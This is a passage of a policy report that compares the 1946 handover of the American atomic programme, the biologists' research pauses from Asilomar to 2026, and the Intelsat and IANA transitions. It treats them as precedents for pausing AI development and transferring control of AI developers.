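| The president | Set the yearly production of bombs and nuclear material, and nominate the commissioners | Relied on the commission for the facts |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress | Hold hearings and demand information; its senators examined nominees | Many members preferred not to know secrets |
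| Military Liaison Committee | Follow the commission's work and present the armed forces' case | Pushed for more weapons rather than for restraint |
| General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers | Advise on technical policy | All its members had worked on the wartime programme |

The scientists had the most influence at first. Oppenheimer chaired their committee, which included Fermi and James Conant, president of Harvard. They knew far more than most of the commissioners, and Hewlett and Duncan call their opinions "almost overriding" in early 1947. The committee gave the new agency some of the tacit knowledge that had left Los Alamos with its senior staff. Some former employees also returned to the laboratory as consultants.

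The same people sat on several of the bodies. A Pentagon committee on atomic energy held its first meeting the day after the General Advisory Committee's. Conant chaired it, Oppenheimer was a member, and its six officers all belonged to the Military Liaison Committee. The War Department then appointed Groves to the liaison committee too, although Lilienthal had objected that having a man who had run the whole project supervise his successors would cause problems. These arrangements put experienced people in a position to notice technical mistakes, but few of them were likely to question whether the country should build more bombs.

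At the February meeting, Oppenheimer was reluctant to put weapons ahead of reactors that could produce electricity, because he hoped to turn atomic energy from a threat into a promise of peace. Fermi argued that the international situation left no choice, and most of the others agreed. The Act gave civilians control, but they chose weapons for much the same reasons as the generals, so the programme did not become mainly civilian.

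Secrecy weakened Congress's oversight of the commission. Senator Vandenberg told the 1947 hearings that he hoped members of the Joint Committee "would never know any of the atomic secrets". Two years later McMahon, who wrote the Act, complained in a speech that only the commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred (FAS, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010). Congress could refuse to confirm a chairman or cut the commission's budget, but most of its members could not judge whether the arsenal was too small or too large.

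### A monopoly at home and a break with Britain

The Act made atomic energy a government monopoly. The commission owned all the nuclear material and controlled the plants that made it, and private companies could work only as its contractors or under its licence. The commission also ran three towns, including Oak Ridge, which had about 40,000 inhabitants and which nobody could visit without a pass. Vandenberg defended Lilienthal in the Senate debate, arguing that Lilienthal's belief in public ownership could hardly endanger free enterprise in an industry that senators had already voted to nationalise.

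The commission also had custody of the bombs. From 1947 the armed services argued that they needed custody of weapons they might have to use at short notice. Truman refused in July 1948, telling his defence secretary that he did not want some "dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. In 1951, during the Korean War, he made an exception and transferred nine bombs to the Air Force. Later presidents moved most of the stockpile to the military. Civilian custody of the weapons, part of the 1946 settlement, lasted only until military planning began to depend on having them close at hand.

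Britain lost more from the handover than the American army did. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and under the Quebec Agreement of 1943 neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent. The 1946 Act stopped the exchange of technical information. Congress had passed it without knowing all the facts, because nobody had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about the wartime agreement to share information.

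At a White House meeting on April 16, 1947, Secretary of War Robert Patterson said the British felt the United States was failing to honour its commitments. Truman replied that he was certain the agreement had ended with the war. Navy Secretary James Forrestal thought American loans had cancelled any debt to Britain. Lilienthal tried to explain the agreement's scope, but nobody seemed interested. The British still had a claim to half of the Congo uranium, which gave them some bargaining power. The handover between two American agencies had also given Britain a reason to develop the technology independently. By the time the two governments agreed on a limited exchange in 1948, Britain had secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

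### From monopoly to the split of 1974

The government monopoly on civilian nuclear power ended first. Alice Buck, a historian at the Department of Energy, explains that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made a private nuclear industry possible and let the United States share the technology with other countries. The Atomic Energy Commission now had to encourage companies to build reactors and decide whether those reactors were safe. Refusing a licence, even for good reasons, would hurt the industry the commission was supposed to create.

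Critics said for years that the Atomic Energy Commission put promoting nuclear power ahead of regulating it. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of reactors. Over the next two years, public hearings revealed that some of its own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing, and another agency took over research, promotion and weapons production. The oil crisis also contributed to the change, because the government wanted one agency to develop all kinds of energy. In 1977 Congress ended the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had come to look more like an ally of the industry than a check on it.

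Separating the two jobs had taken twenty years, even though the conflict between them was visible from the start. The three AI bills now before Congress could have a similar problem, because they would all put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business grow.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The army's handover resembles what might happen to an AI company during a slowdown in several ways. The pace of work dropped, the best people had other offers, and the existing management hesitated to spend money on a future it would not control. A deadline seems to have helped at Los Alamos, where people decided whether to stay once they stood to lose something by waiting. An AI company that had to wait more than a year for Congress to choose its new owner could expect similar losses of staff, perhaps larger ones, since its engineers could move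 to a competitor immediately.

The legal position was much simpler in 1946 because the developer was already part of the government. The commission did not have to compensate shareholders or fight a case like *Youngstown*. The commitment problem was also milder because the army and the commission both answered to the president and Congress, who could enforce the terms and change them later. Neither side in the Baruch negotiations had such an authority above it. An American AI company could appeal to Congress and the courts if an American successor broke its promises, but it would have little protection if the successor were an international body.

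The United States also had time for the delay because no other country had a bomb until 1949. A leader in AI might not have as much. If it started seven months ahead and worked at half its normal pace for sixteen and a half months while its rival kept going at full speed, it would end a little more than a month behind.

Neglect would also affect an AI model differently. Without skilled people and fresh polonium, the bombs of 1946 gradually became unusable, which limited the harm anyone could have done with them during the confusion. Model weights don't decay, so a successor that lost most of a company's engineers would still have a model that ran as well as before, but fewer people who could tell when it was misbehaving.

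## What happened after biologists paused their own research?

Biologists have slowed their work on purpose several times since the 1970s, whereas the American bomb programme slowed by accident while its transfer to a new owner was pending. Governments usually gained new authority over the biologists' work as a result. The first pause concerned recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The later ones concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties and can make it more transmissible or more harmful. These are probably the closest precedents for a pause in AI followed by new control, although the biologists depended on public money far more than AI companies do.

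### From a letter to a conference

In 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the dangers of the new technique. The Academy set up a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and the rest of the eleven-member committee published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment, which might have spread antibiotic resistance, toxins or the genes of animal viruses among bacteria. They admitted they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

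The signatories had no power to stop anyone, but the field was small and they were among its leaders, so other scientists generally complied. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider taking over by setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. The NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee within three months.

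Berg and his colleagues were vaguer about when the pause should end. They asked scientists to wait until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and there was "some resolution of the outstanding questions".

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, to decide whether to resume the research. They reached agreement at noon on February 27, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH later that year and had to turn their agreement into rules.

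The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* let most work proceed under one of four levels of containment, chosen by estimated risk. The lowest level required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required airlocks and showers. Scientists were still to defer work with the most dangerous pathogens, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of any culture that might make something harmful.

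The participants had learned little about the hazards in those seven months, and they said the hazards had been extremely difficult to evaluate. They were willing to end most of the pause mainly because of a new idea for a safeguard, which was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They expected to have these bacteria soon, but it took more than a year to produce a strain that the NIH would certify.

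The biologists intended their rules to apply only until national authorities wrote their own. The rules would start strict and loosen as knowledge improved. The NIH issued its guidelines on June 23, 1976, sixteen months after the conference.

### Why the funder became the regulator

The NIH paid for most recombinant DNA research in the United States and ran leading laboratories of its own. It therefore had the experts to write rules, and it could withdraw grants from scientists who broke them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives these as the main reasons the NIH became the regulator. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not fairly regulate research that it also paid for. A similar conflict of interest had helped lead Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

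Fredrickson wanted guidelines rather than a law because the NIH could revise guidelines quickly as the science changed. Scientists also found them easier to accept. He published the 1976 guidelines before finishing a study of their environmental impact because he thought it urgent to let research continue. The environmental group Friends of the Earth sued. By his own estimate, the controversy took up a third to half of his working hours from 1976 to 1978.

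Congress could have put someone other than the NIH in charge of overseeing recombinant DNA research. Its members introduced twelve bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, which would have temporarily overridden local rules, but more ambitious bills soon displaced it. Some members wanted strict penalties, while others trusted scientists or preferred to leave the matter to towns and states. None of the bills passed, so the NIH remained in charge, although Congress had never chosen it for the role.

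### The city council that stopped Harvard

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated televised meeting about banning all recombinant DNA research in the city, including at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). At a calmer meeting in July, the council agreed to a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended.

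The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of local residents, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA, whether the research should be allowed in the city. The board heard testimony for months, then recommended allowing it under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the council adopted these recommendations in a city ordinance. A local biohazards committee reviewed proposed experiments and inspected laboratories.

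The city gained a power the NIH lacked, because an ordinance binds researchers no matter who funds them. Residents without specialist training also reached nearly the same conclusion about safety as the scientists, which made it more credible because the residents' careers did not depend on the answer.

### Looser rules, and companies outside them

In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for the NIH, added lay members to its advisory committee. Fredrickson worried they would not understand the science, but later decided they had helped to calm the politics. New guidelines took effect in January 1979. They relaxed the containment rules for the most common laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, after experiments with it had caused no harm, and they gave universities more of the responsibility for enforcement. By about 1982 the committee had handed most of its remaining oversight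 to local institutions.

The NIH relaxed its rules in steps, so it could have tightened them again if something had gone wrong. The National Library of Medicine reports that no recombinant DNA experiment accidentally produced a new epidemic pathogen in the three decades that followed.

The guidelines did much less to control private companies. NIH (2026) describes them as a condition of its funding, so a company that took no NIH money could ignore them without losing a grant. According to the National Library of Medicine, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories comply. A company that would one day need approval for a drug had reason to do so. But a committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that existing laws could not cover all recombinant DNA research, and in 1980 the NIH introduced a voluntary compliance scheme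 for companies.

The rules applied unevenly in the race to make human insulin in bacteria. In 1978 a Harvard team had to travel to a British military laboratory because the guidelines required the highest level of containment for its work with human DNA. Genentech, a company founded two months before the guidelines came out, used genes that its partners had made chemically. The guidelines barely restricted such genes, and Genentech announced its success that September. OODA Loop's *Beneath the Biotech Boom* points out that Asilomar's ideas were meant for academic research, and that standards for industrial products came later.

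The guidelines are still in force after fifty years. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft replacement that would cover all biohazards. It would apply to all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH doesn't fund. The agency also asked how to encourage other institutions to comply voluntarily. A rule that depends on grants would have little force over frontier AI developers, whose money comes mainly from investors and customers.

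### Restraint or self-protection?

Admirers of Asilomar see it as proof that scientists can act responsibly before anyone is hurt. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, describe several recent failures of oversight but argue that the early history of the NIH guidelines shows that effective self-regulation is feasible. The scientists gave up experiments that could have made their careers, even though nobody had demonstrated the risk that worried them.

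Critics reply that the scientists kept control by defining the problem narrowly. The organisers treated it as a question of laboratory safety and kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. In a case study of the conference, Katja Grace describes the designers of its guidelines as mostly scientists. The scientists were also about to have a financial interest in the outcome. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and both inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the July letter. Boyer later co-founded Genentech. The Asilomar statement mentions industrial use only briefly, as a possible source of serious problems in the longer term.

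The participants had mixed motives. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder* describes them as excited by what they might discover and "terrified" of accidentally creating a disease. On the last evening, lawyers warned them that they could be sued if someone was harmed, which made an agreement more attractive.

If the scientists were trying to keep outsiders away, they nearly failed. Fredrickson thinks that by restricting themselves, they endangered the freedom their work depended on. After they said publicly that their research might be dangerous, legislators, city councils and campaigners wanted a say in it, and the dispute lasted about five years.

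The later safety record supports the admirers on the narrow question of laboratory accidents, but the critics have the better case on who got to decide. The people who wanted to do the research chose which risks to discuss, ended the pause themselves and designed the first rules. The national committee gained more outsiders only after the main decisions. Karpf made much the same objection to Amodei's proposal.

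### The gain-of-function pauses

In 2011 a controversy broke out over research that had made bird flu transmissible between mammals. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause, which lasted a year. They ended it themselves in January 2013 but left governments to set the conditions for resuming the work, and said that nobody should restart in a country that had not yet done so. The United States was one such country, and Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that its government published two new policies a month later.

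The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, when it stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said the pause had halted 21 projects and the agency had made exceptions for 10 of them. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the NIH began accepting proposals again with an extra review step, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017). A panel in the Department of Health and Human Services, the NIH's parent department, would weigh the risks and benefits of the most dangerous proposals.

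Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. It could review only the proposals that the funding agencies chose to send it. Britschgi's article appeared in the libertarian magazine *Reason* and relies heavily on critics of gain-of-function research. Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, told the Senate that American oversight of pathogen research was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world. Both could be right, since other countries may do even less.

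The Biden administration tried to tighten the system with a policy that merged two earlier sets of rules. Universities prepared for it to take effect on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered that it be revised or replaced, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

### What the 2025 order replaced, and with what

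The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research at least until a new policy was complete. Trump gave his science office 120 days to write one. Two days after the order, the NIH stopped accepting new proposals for such research, and in July it suspended 40 existing projects.

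Even people who wanted tougher rules criticised the choice of projects. Britschgi reports that the list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, but almost nothing on viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and prominent critic of gain-of-function research, accused NIH staff in charge of virus research of failing to report their own projects. Whether or not he is right, a government that orders a sudden stop depends heavily on the cooperation of the people who already run the programme. Although the president formally controlled the suspension, lower-level officials had much of the effective control.

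The science office missed its September 2025 deadline by more than ten months. The replacement, U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), carries the date July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. For research that might meet the definition, it sets up a chain of review:

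1. The scientist decides whether the proposal might qualify and states the answer in writing.
2. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to assess its risks and benefits and plan safeguards.
3. A single national review body examines the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
4. The funding agency decides whether to pay for the work.

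The national body can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work doesn't qualify. If a statement is false, the institution can lose its current federal funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The White House has the final say over how every agency carries out the policy. So the NIH has less freedom than before to decide what counts as risky, although the funding agencies set up the new review body themselves and can still make the final decision on a grant.

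Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that the old rules relied mainly on lists of pathogens, while the new ones depend on what the research might lead to. That covers dangers nobody has listed, but it leaves scientists less sure what the government allows. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said the possible outcomes "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). An official of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk stopping useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

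Private research is still mostly outside the rules, as it was in 1976. The main exception is a federal programme that controls who may hold certain pathogens and toxins. Trump's order had called for a strategy on research without federal funding, along with any necessary legislation, within 180 days. More than fourteen months later, the new policy said that a working group would explore the question and that stopping all such research would need a new law. Until then, the government "strongly encouraged" institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warned that not doing so might count against them if they ever applied for it.

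The suspension was still in force in early December 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps it in place until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system exists. The review body was due by October 18 and the guidance by November 17, though another part of the policy gives agencies 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January. The NIH had published no notice that the review body or the guidance was ready. The 40 projects remained on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, as the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Scientists quoted there noted that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

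### How the pauses compare

| Pause | Length | Who ended it, and by what test | Work affected | Did a successor exist beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 7 months | Scientists, who judged that containment could match the risk | Two types of experiment; no count of projects | The NIH did, but its committee came during the pause |
| Cambridge, 1976 | 7 months | The city council, once a residents' board was satisfied with the safeguards | Riskier experiments in one city | No |
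| Bird flu, 2012 | 12 months | The researchers, who judged that governments had had time to respond | Laboratories of 39 signatories | Partly; new US policies came during and just after it |
| US funding, 2014 | 38 months | The NIH, once new review rules existed | 21 projects, of which 10 later got exceptions | No |
| US funding, 2025 | 19 months so far | Still in force; ends when guidance and a review body exist | 40 NIH projects | No; the order stopped a new policy from taking effect the next day |

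Scientists ended their own pauses fairly soon, based on their own assessment of their work. The government's two funding pauses lasted longer because each depended on officials finishing a new review system. When a pause is set to end once a review body exists, it is easy to verify that the condition has been met, but meeting it doesn't show that the research has become safer. Officials who are late also have no reason to hurry, since the delay holds up the scientists' work rather than their own. Someone who wanted to keep the research stopped could leave the review body unfinished.

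Five cases are too few to show that preparing a successor in advance shortens a pause. The government pauses also faced more difficult politics, especially after COVID-19, and the 1974 letter covered a technique that almost every molecular biologist wanted to use.

Cambridge's pause began with no successor in place but still ended after seven months. The council had set an end date that it could extend only by public vote, and had asked one small group to answer a single question. Federal agencies also had a deadline in 2025, but the suspension continued after they missed it.

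## Can an operator be replaced in planned stages?

During the biologists' later pauses, work stopped until officials had finished a review system. In two other handovers, the service kept running while the parties built the successor, though both handovers finished late. In the 1970s Intelsat, which owned the first global network of communications satellites, took over management of that network from an American company. In 2016 the US government stopped supervising the internet's central registry of names and addresses.

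Intelsat began under an interim arrangement, a set of temporary rules for who decides that the parties must replace at a set date or event. The American role in the internet registry was also temporary, but for sixteen years nobody set a firm date for ending it.

### Why the United States offered temporary terms

In 1962 Congress authorized the Communications Satellite Corporation, or COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. The United States had the technology to build one alone, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the country chose partners. The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, but the Americans led in communications satellites, and a shared network that reached poor countries would be a propaganda victory. The telephone company AT&T was also planning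 its own system, which officials expected to serve mainly rich countries.

American officials wanted a deal quickly, so they negotiated only with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. They avoided the United Nations, where the Soviet Union could have caused delays and developing countries would have wanted one vote each. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology. They expected to catch up, so they wanted terms they could reopen later. The American negotiators had foreseen having to make promises about the future in exchange for early control, and they tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The parties signed in August 1964, two years after Congress had acted.

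Early control was worth more to the United States than later control because the first big decision was which type of satellite to use. AT&T was working on satellites in lower orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to track them. The government preferred satellites that stay above one point on the equator, because simple ground stations could use them, including those in poor countries and at military outposts. Intelsat launched its first satellite, of the type the government wanted, in April 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. In terms of the two-period handover example, the United States put a low value on the second period.

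COMSAT gave a more neutral reason for the temporary terms. COMSAT News (1969) said space technology was developing too fast for anyone to foresee everything permanent rules would have to cover. Both reasons may be true.

### What 61% of the votes could do

The temporary rules are in Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). COMSAT managed the network under a committee of the members, whose votes depended on how much international telephone traffic each was expected to have. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, but the annex to the treaty lists 61.0%, and the nineteen founders' shares add up to 100 only with that figure. New members could take at most 17% of the votes between them, so the American share could not fall below

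61 × 0.83 ≈ 50.6%

The United States could therefore win any ordinary vote by itself, as long as enough other members attended. Fourteen kinds of decision needed more support, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts. For these, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5, for a total of 73.5 at the start. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5, for a total of 69.5, on some decisions needed to complete the first global network.

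Suppose the United States wanted to award a satellite contract for that network and every European member objected. Canada had 3.75 votes, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. If all three supported the Americans, the total was

61 + 3.75 + 2.75 + 2 = 69.5

The contract would fail at first and pass after 60 days with exactly the votes required. If only Britain, with 8.4 votes, joined the Americans, the total would be 69.4 and the contract would fail both times. The Europeans could delay a decision of this kind, but to block it they had to win over Canada, Australia or Japan. Nothing could pass against the Americans, because all the other members together had only 39 votes.

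In practice the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, according to Forethought.

### The renegotiation

The 1964 agreement required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1, 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and the members were to aim for new terms by January 1, 1970. The new terms had to protect members' investments and give every member a chance to influence policy. If the talks failed, the temporary terms would stay in force indefinitely, so the United States could have kept its majority by refusing every proposal.

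The United States gave up little in its opening offer. A government briefing paper, *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, proposed to keep COMSAT as manager "at least for the present". Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969, described the talks in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). The man who had led the delegation two before him had hoped to finish in a single conference, but the talks lasted 27 months. Intelsat grew from 69 to 79 members during the talks, and most wanted an organisation less dominated by the United States. In 1970 Japan and Australia broke the deadlock with a compromise. In May 1971, 73 of the 79 members approved the final text and none voted against it.

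The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971) took effect on February 12, 1973, more than three years after the target date. It created a board on which no member could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the network. If the board could not agree unanimously, it could approve an important decision with the support of either at least four governors who held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could prevent the first kind of majority alone, but to be sure of blocking a decision, it needed three other governors to vote against it too, whereas before 1973 it had been able to block anything by itself.

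Washburn said COMSAT's managers gave way because they saw the change as inevitable. Other countries' use of the network was growing faster than America's, so the American share would shrink anyway. He recalled that COMSAT's chairman seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat, while the company's chief negotiator fought hard on each point and then moved on. Washburn was speaking fourteen years later about a treaty he was proud of, and he may have remembered the company as more willing than it was.

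The other members also had some control in practice. Any of them could leave on three months' notice, and each country owned or approved the ground stations on its own territory. A satellite call needs a station at both ends, so an American network that no other country connected to would have been nearly useless. This dependence probably did more to keep the United States negotiating than its written duty to do so.

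The United States still had the rockets. When it launched the two Franco-German Symphonie communications satellites in 1974 and 1975, it insisted that they not compete commercially with Intelsat. European governments responded by developing their own rocket, Ariane.

### Six years to change the manager

The treaty set dates for replacing COMSAT:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible after February 1973 | Intelsat appoints a Secretary General for finance and administration; COMSAT keeps the technical work under a contract |
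| February 1974 | The board begins to study permanent management, with reports from at least three outside consultants |
| End of 1976 | A Director General replaces the Secretary General and starts to supervise COMSAT |
| February 1977 | The board recommends a structure for Intelsat's own staff |
| February 1978 | An assembly of all members, with one vote each, adopts a structure |
| February 1979 | COMSAT's contract ends and the new management is fully in place |

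The Secretary General's staff could watch COMSAT negotiate major contracts but could not take part or give it orders. They had almost four years to learn how the network ran before anyone from Intelsat took charge of it. The Director General then supervised COMSAT for about two years before its contract ended.

Other delegations had wanted a faster handover, according to Washburn. As part of the compromise, the Director General had to contract out technical work "to the maximum extent practicable" even after the handover. COMSAT could expect to keep some of the business, so it had a reason to cooperate. People who knew the satellites could also stay in their jobs. Management passed to Intelsat in 1979, as planned.

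### The internet's address book

When someone types the name of a website, the domain name system finds the numeric address of the computer that hosts it. The root zone file, at the top of this system, lists all the endings, such as .com and .uk, and the computers that keep the records for each. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, or IANA, processes changes to this file. It also hands out blocks of numeric addresses to regional registries and keeps lists of the codes that internet software uses.

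The University of Southern California originally did this work under a military research contract. In 1998 the Clinton administration decided to pass it to a new non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN). ICANN took on the university's key staff and gained access to its computers. The government kept a supervisory role, which it described as temporary. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, gave ICANN a contract to run IANA. Whenever ICANN wanted to change the root zone file, NTIA checked that it had followed the rules and then told another company, Verisign, to make the change.

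NTIA could give the IANA contract to somebody else, so its role was larger than the "limited and clerical" one its *IANA Stewardship Transition Proposal Assessment Report* (2016) describes. In March 2012 it cancelled the competition for the next contract because no bid met its requirements, and ICANN had to apply again.

In 2013 Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance increased foreign pressure on the United States to leave. On March 14, 2014, NTIA announced that it intended to do so and asked ICANN to organise the planning. The plan had to have broad support and meet four conditions:

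- It had to support the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, campaigners and governments make policy together.
- It had to keep the domain name system secure and stable.
- It had to meet the needs of the organisations that rely on IANA.
- It had to keep the internet open.

NTIA also said it would reject any successor run by a government or an organisation of governments. It let the registry's users design the new arrangements, but its own role would not change until it accepted their plan.

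### Who would supervise ICANN?

ICANN remained the operator in this handover after its supervisor left. Once the contract ended, nobody would be able to replace ICANN if it abused its role. Milton Mueller, a professor at Syracuse University, warned at the time that ICANN, like any organisation, "wants to achieve autonomy and strengthen itself" and would need outside forces to restrain it (CircleID, 2014).

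The planners therefore gave five groups seven powers over ICANN's board. The groups represented companies and others concerned with general domain endings such as .com, operators of country endings such as .uk, regional address registries, ordinary users, and governments.

| What the groups can do | Groups that must agree |
|---|---|
| Reject ICANN's budget or plans | 4 of 5 |
| Remove the whole board | 4 of 5 |
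| Reject the board's decisions about reviews of IANA | 4 of 5 |
| Remove a single director | 3 of 5 |
| Reject a change to the ordinary bylaws | 3 of 5 |
| Approve a change to the most important bylaws | 3 of 5 |
| Start an independent review whose result is binding | 3 of 5 |

Two groups can stop any of these actions by objecting. A group that wants to use a power must win a second group's support and then discuss the problem with the board in a public forum. If the board ignores the result, the groups can go to court in California. Governments are one of the five groups, so they cannot remove the board by themselves even if they all agree.

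The planners also moved the registry's work into a separate subsidiary of ICANN. If the subsidiary performed badly and other remedies failed, its customers could give the work to another operator. The planners hardly changed the daily procedures. By NTIA's count, participants spent more than 26,000 hours on the whole plan, about a year of full-time work for thirteen people.

### A missed deadline, Congress and a court

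ICANN's contract was due to expire on September 30, 2015. The groups were supposed to submit their proposals by mid-January of that year but were more than six months late, as one participant noted in the email discussion *WSJ says USDOC renews ICANN contract through Sept 2016* (2015). NTIA asked them how long they needed. NTIA's *An Update on the IANA Transition*, published that August, announced an extension to September 2016, with options for up to three more years. The delay did not harm users because the old system kept working.

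NTIA also asked Verisign and ICANN to test how the root zone would work without NTIA. They ran the new process alongside the old one for three months in 2016 and compared the files each produced. ICANN had delivered the full plan in March, and in June NTIA found that the plan met the conditions. ICANN then had to complete a list of tasks before the contract ended. NTIA's *Update on the IANA Transition* (2016) confirmed on August 16 that ICANN had finished them or would do so in time.

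Members of Congress had been cautious from the start. One statement in a collection by ICANN (2014) called close oversight by Congress "vital" and ruled out any transfer to a government. From December 2014, Congress used its annual spending laws to bar NTIA from spending money on giving up its role. Planning continued, and the second ban ran through September 30, 2016, the day the extended contract expired. That month Senator Ted Cruz tried to renew the ban, arguing that the handover would help authoritarian governments censor the internet, but Congress passed a temporary budget without it.

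Two days before the deadline, the attorneys general of Texas, Arizona, Oklahoma and Nevada sued, arguing that the administration was giving away government property without the approval of Congress and leaving their states under ICANN's "unchecked control" (UPI, 2016). On September 30 a federal judge refused to stop the handover. *Judge says IANA transition suit unlikely to succeed* (Murphy, 2016) reports that he found, among other reasons, that the states had not shown a good chance of winning or a serious threat of harm that a court could not later undo. The contract ended that night. The states dropped their suit two weeks later, according to Domain Mondo's *IANA Transition* (2016).

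### How the successors turned out

The United States did most to create Intelsat but later did a lot to weaken it. During the talks it wanted a single global system, while the Europeans wanted the right to build regional ones. Under the compromise, a country planning a rival system had to consult the other members, who could say whether it would harm Intelsat but could not forbid it. In 1985 the US Federal Communications Commission approved private rivals. Washburn told the COMSAT History Project that if the United States went ahead despite an unfavourable finding, it would be "thumbing its nose" at nearly every other country.

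Intelsat also had trouble with its own management, even though its board represented more than a hundred countries. Richard Colino, who had taken part in the negotiations for COMSAT, became Director General. The board dismissed him in 1986, and he pleaded guilty the next year to defrauding the organisation over the construction of its headquarters.

Undersea fibre-optic cables took much of Intelsat's telephone business in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge all users the same prices, so when competition forced it to charge rich countries less, it also lost revenue from poor countries that had no cables. Its members privatised it in 2001. The private company filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and the Luxembourg operator SES bought it in 2025.

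ICANN's critics say it pays too much attention to the industry it oversees. In 2019 it removed the limits on the price of .org addresses, which many charities use, although thousands of people had objected. Later that year the non-profit owner of the .org registry agreed to sell it to a private equity firm for more than $1.1 billion. ICANN refused consent in April 2020, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to. The five groups did not use their new powers to stop either the price change or the sale. An independent panel found that ICANN had broken its own rules on openness when it removed the price limits, but the finding came in 2022, too late to affect the decision.

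In the .org case, the most effective outside check came from the state of California, which had legal authority over ICANN as a Californian non-profit, although NTIA had insisted that no government should take over NTIA's role.

### Good planning or low stakes?

In both handovers, a date or a duty kept the transfer under discussion, and experienced staff kept the service running. The parties also got some evidence before the final step, from a technical trial at ICANN and from the two years in which Intelsat's Director General supervised COMSAT.

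The deadlines did not force anyone to finish on time. The permanent Intelsat terms arrived 37 months late and the internet handover 12 months late. But a working service stayed in place after each missed date, so the parties could take longer without causing damage. In 1946, by contrast, nobody knew who would own the American bomb programme or when, and its reactors and main laboratory deteriorated while Congress argued. The comparison suggests that a named successor and a timetable are useful, though the bomb programme had many other problems.

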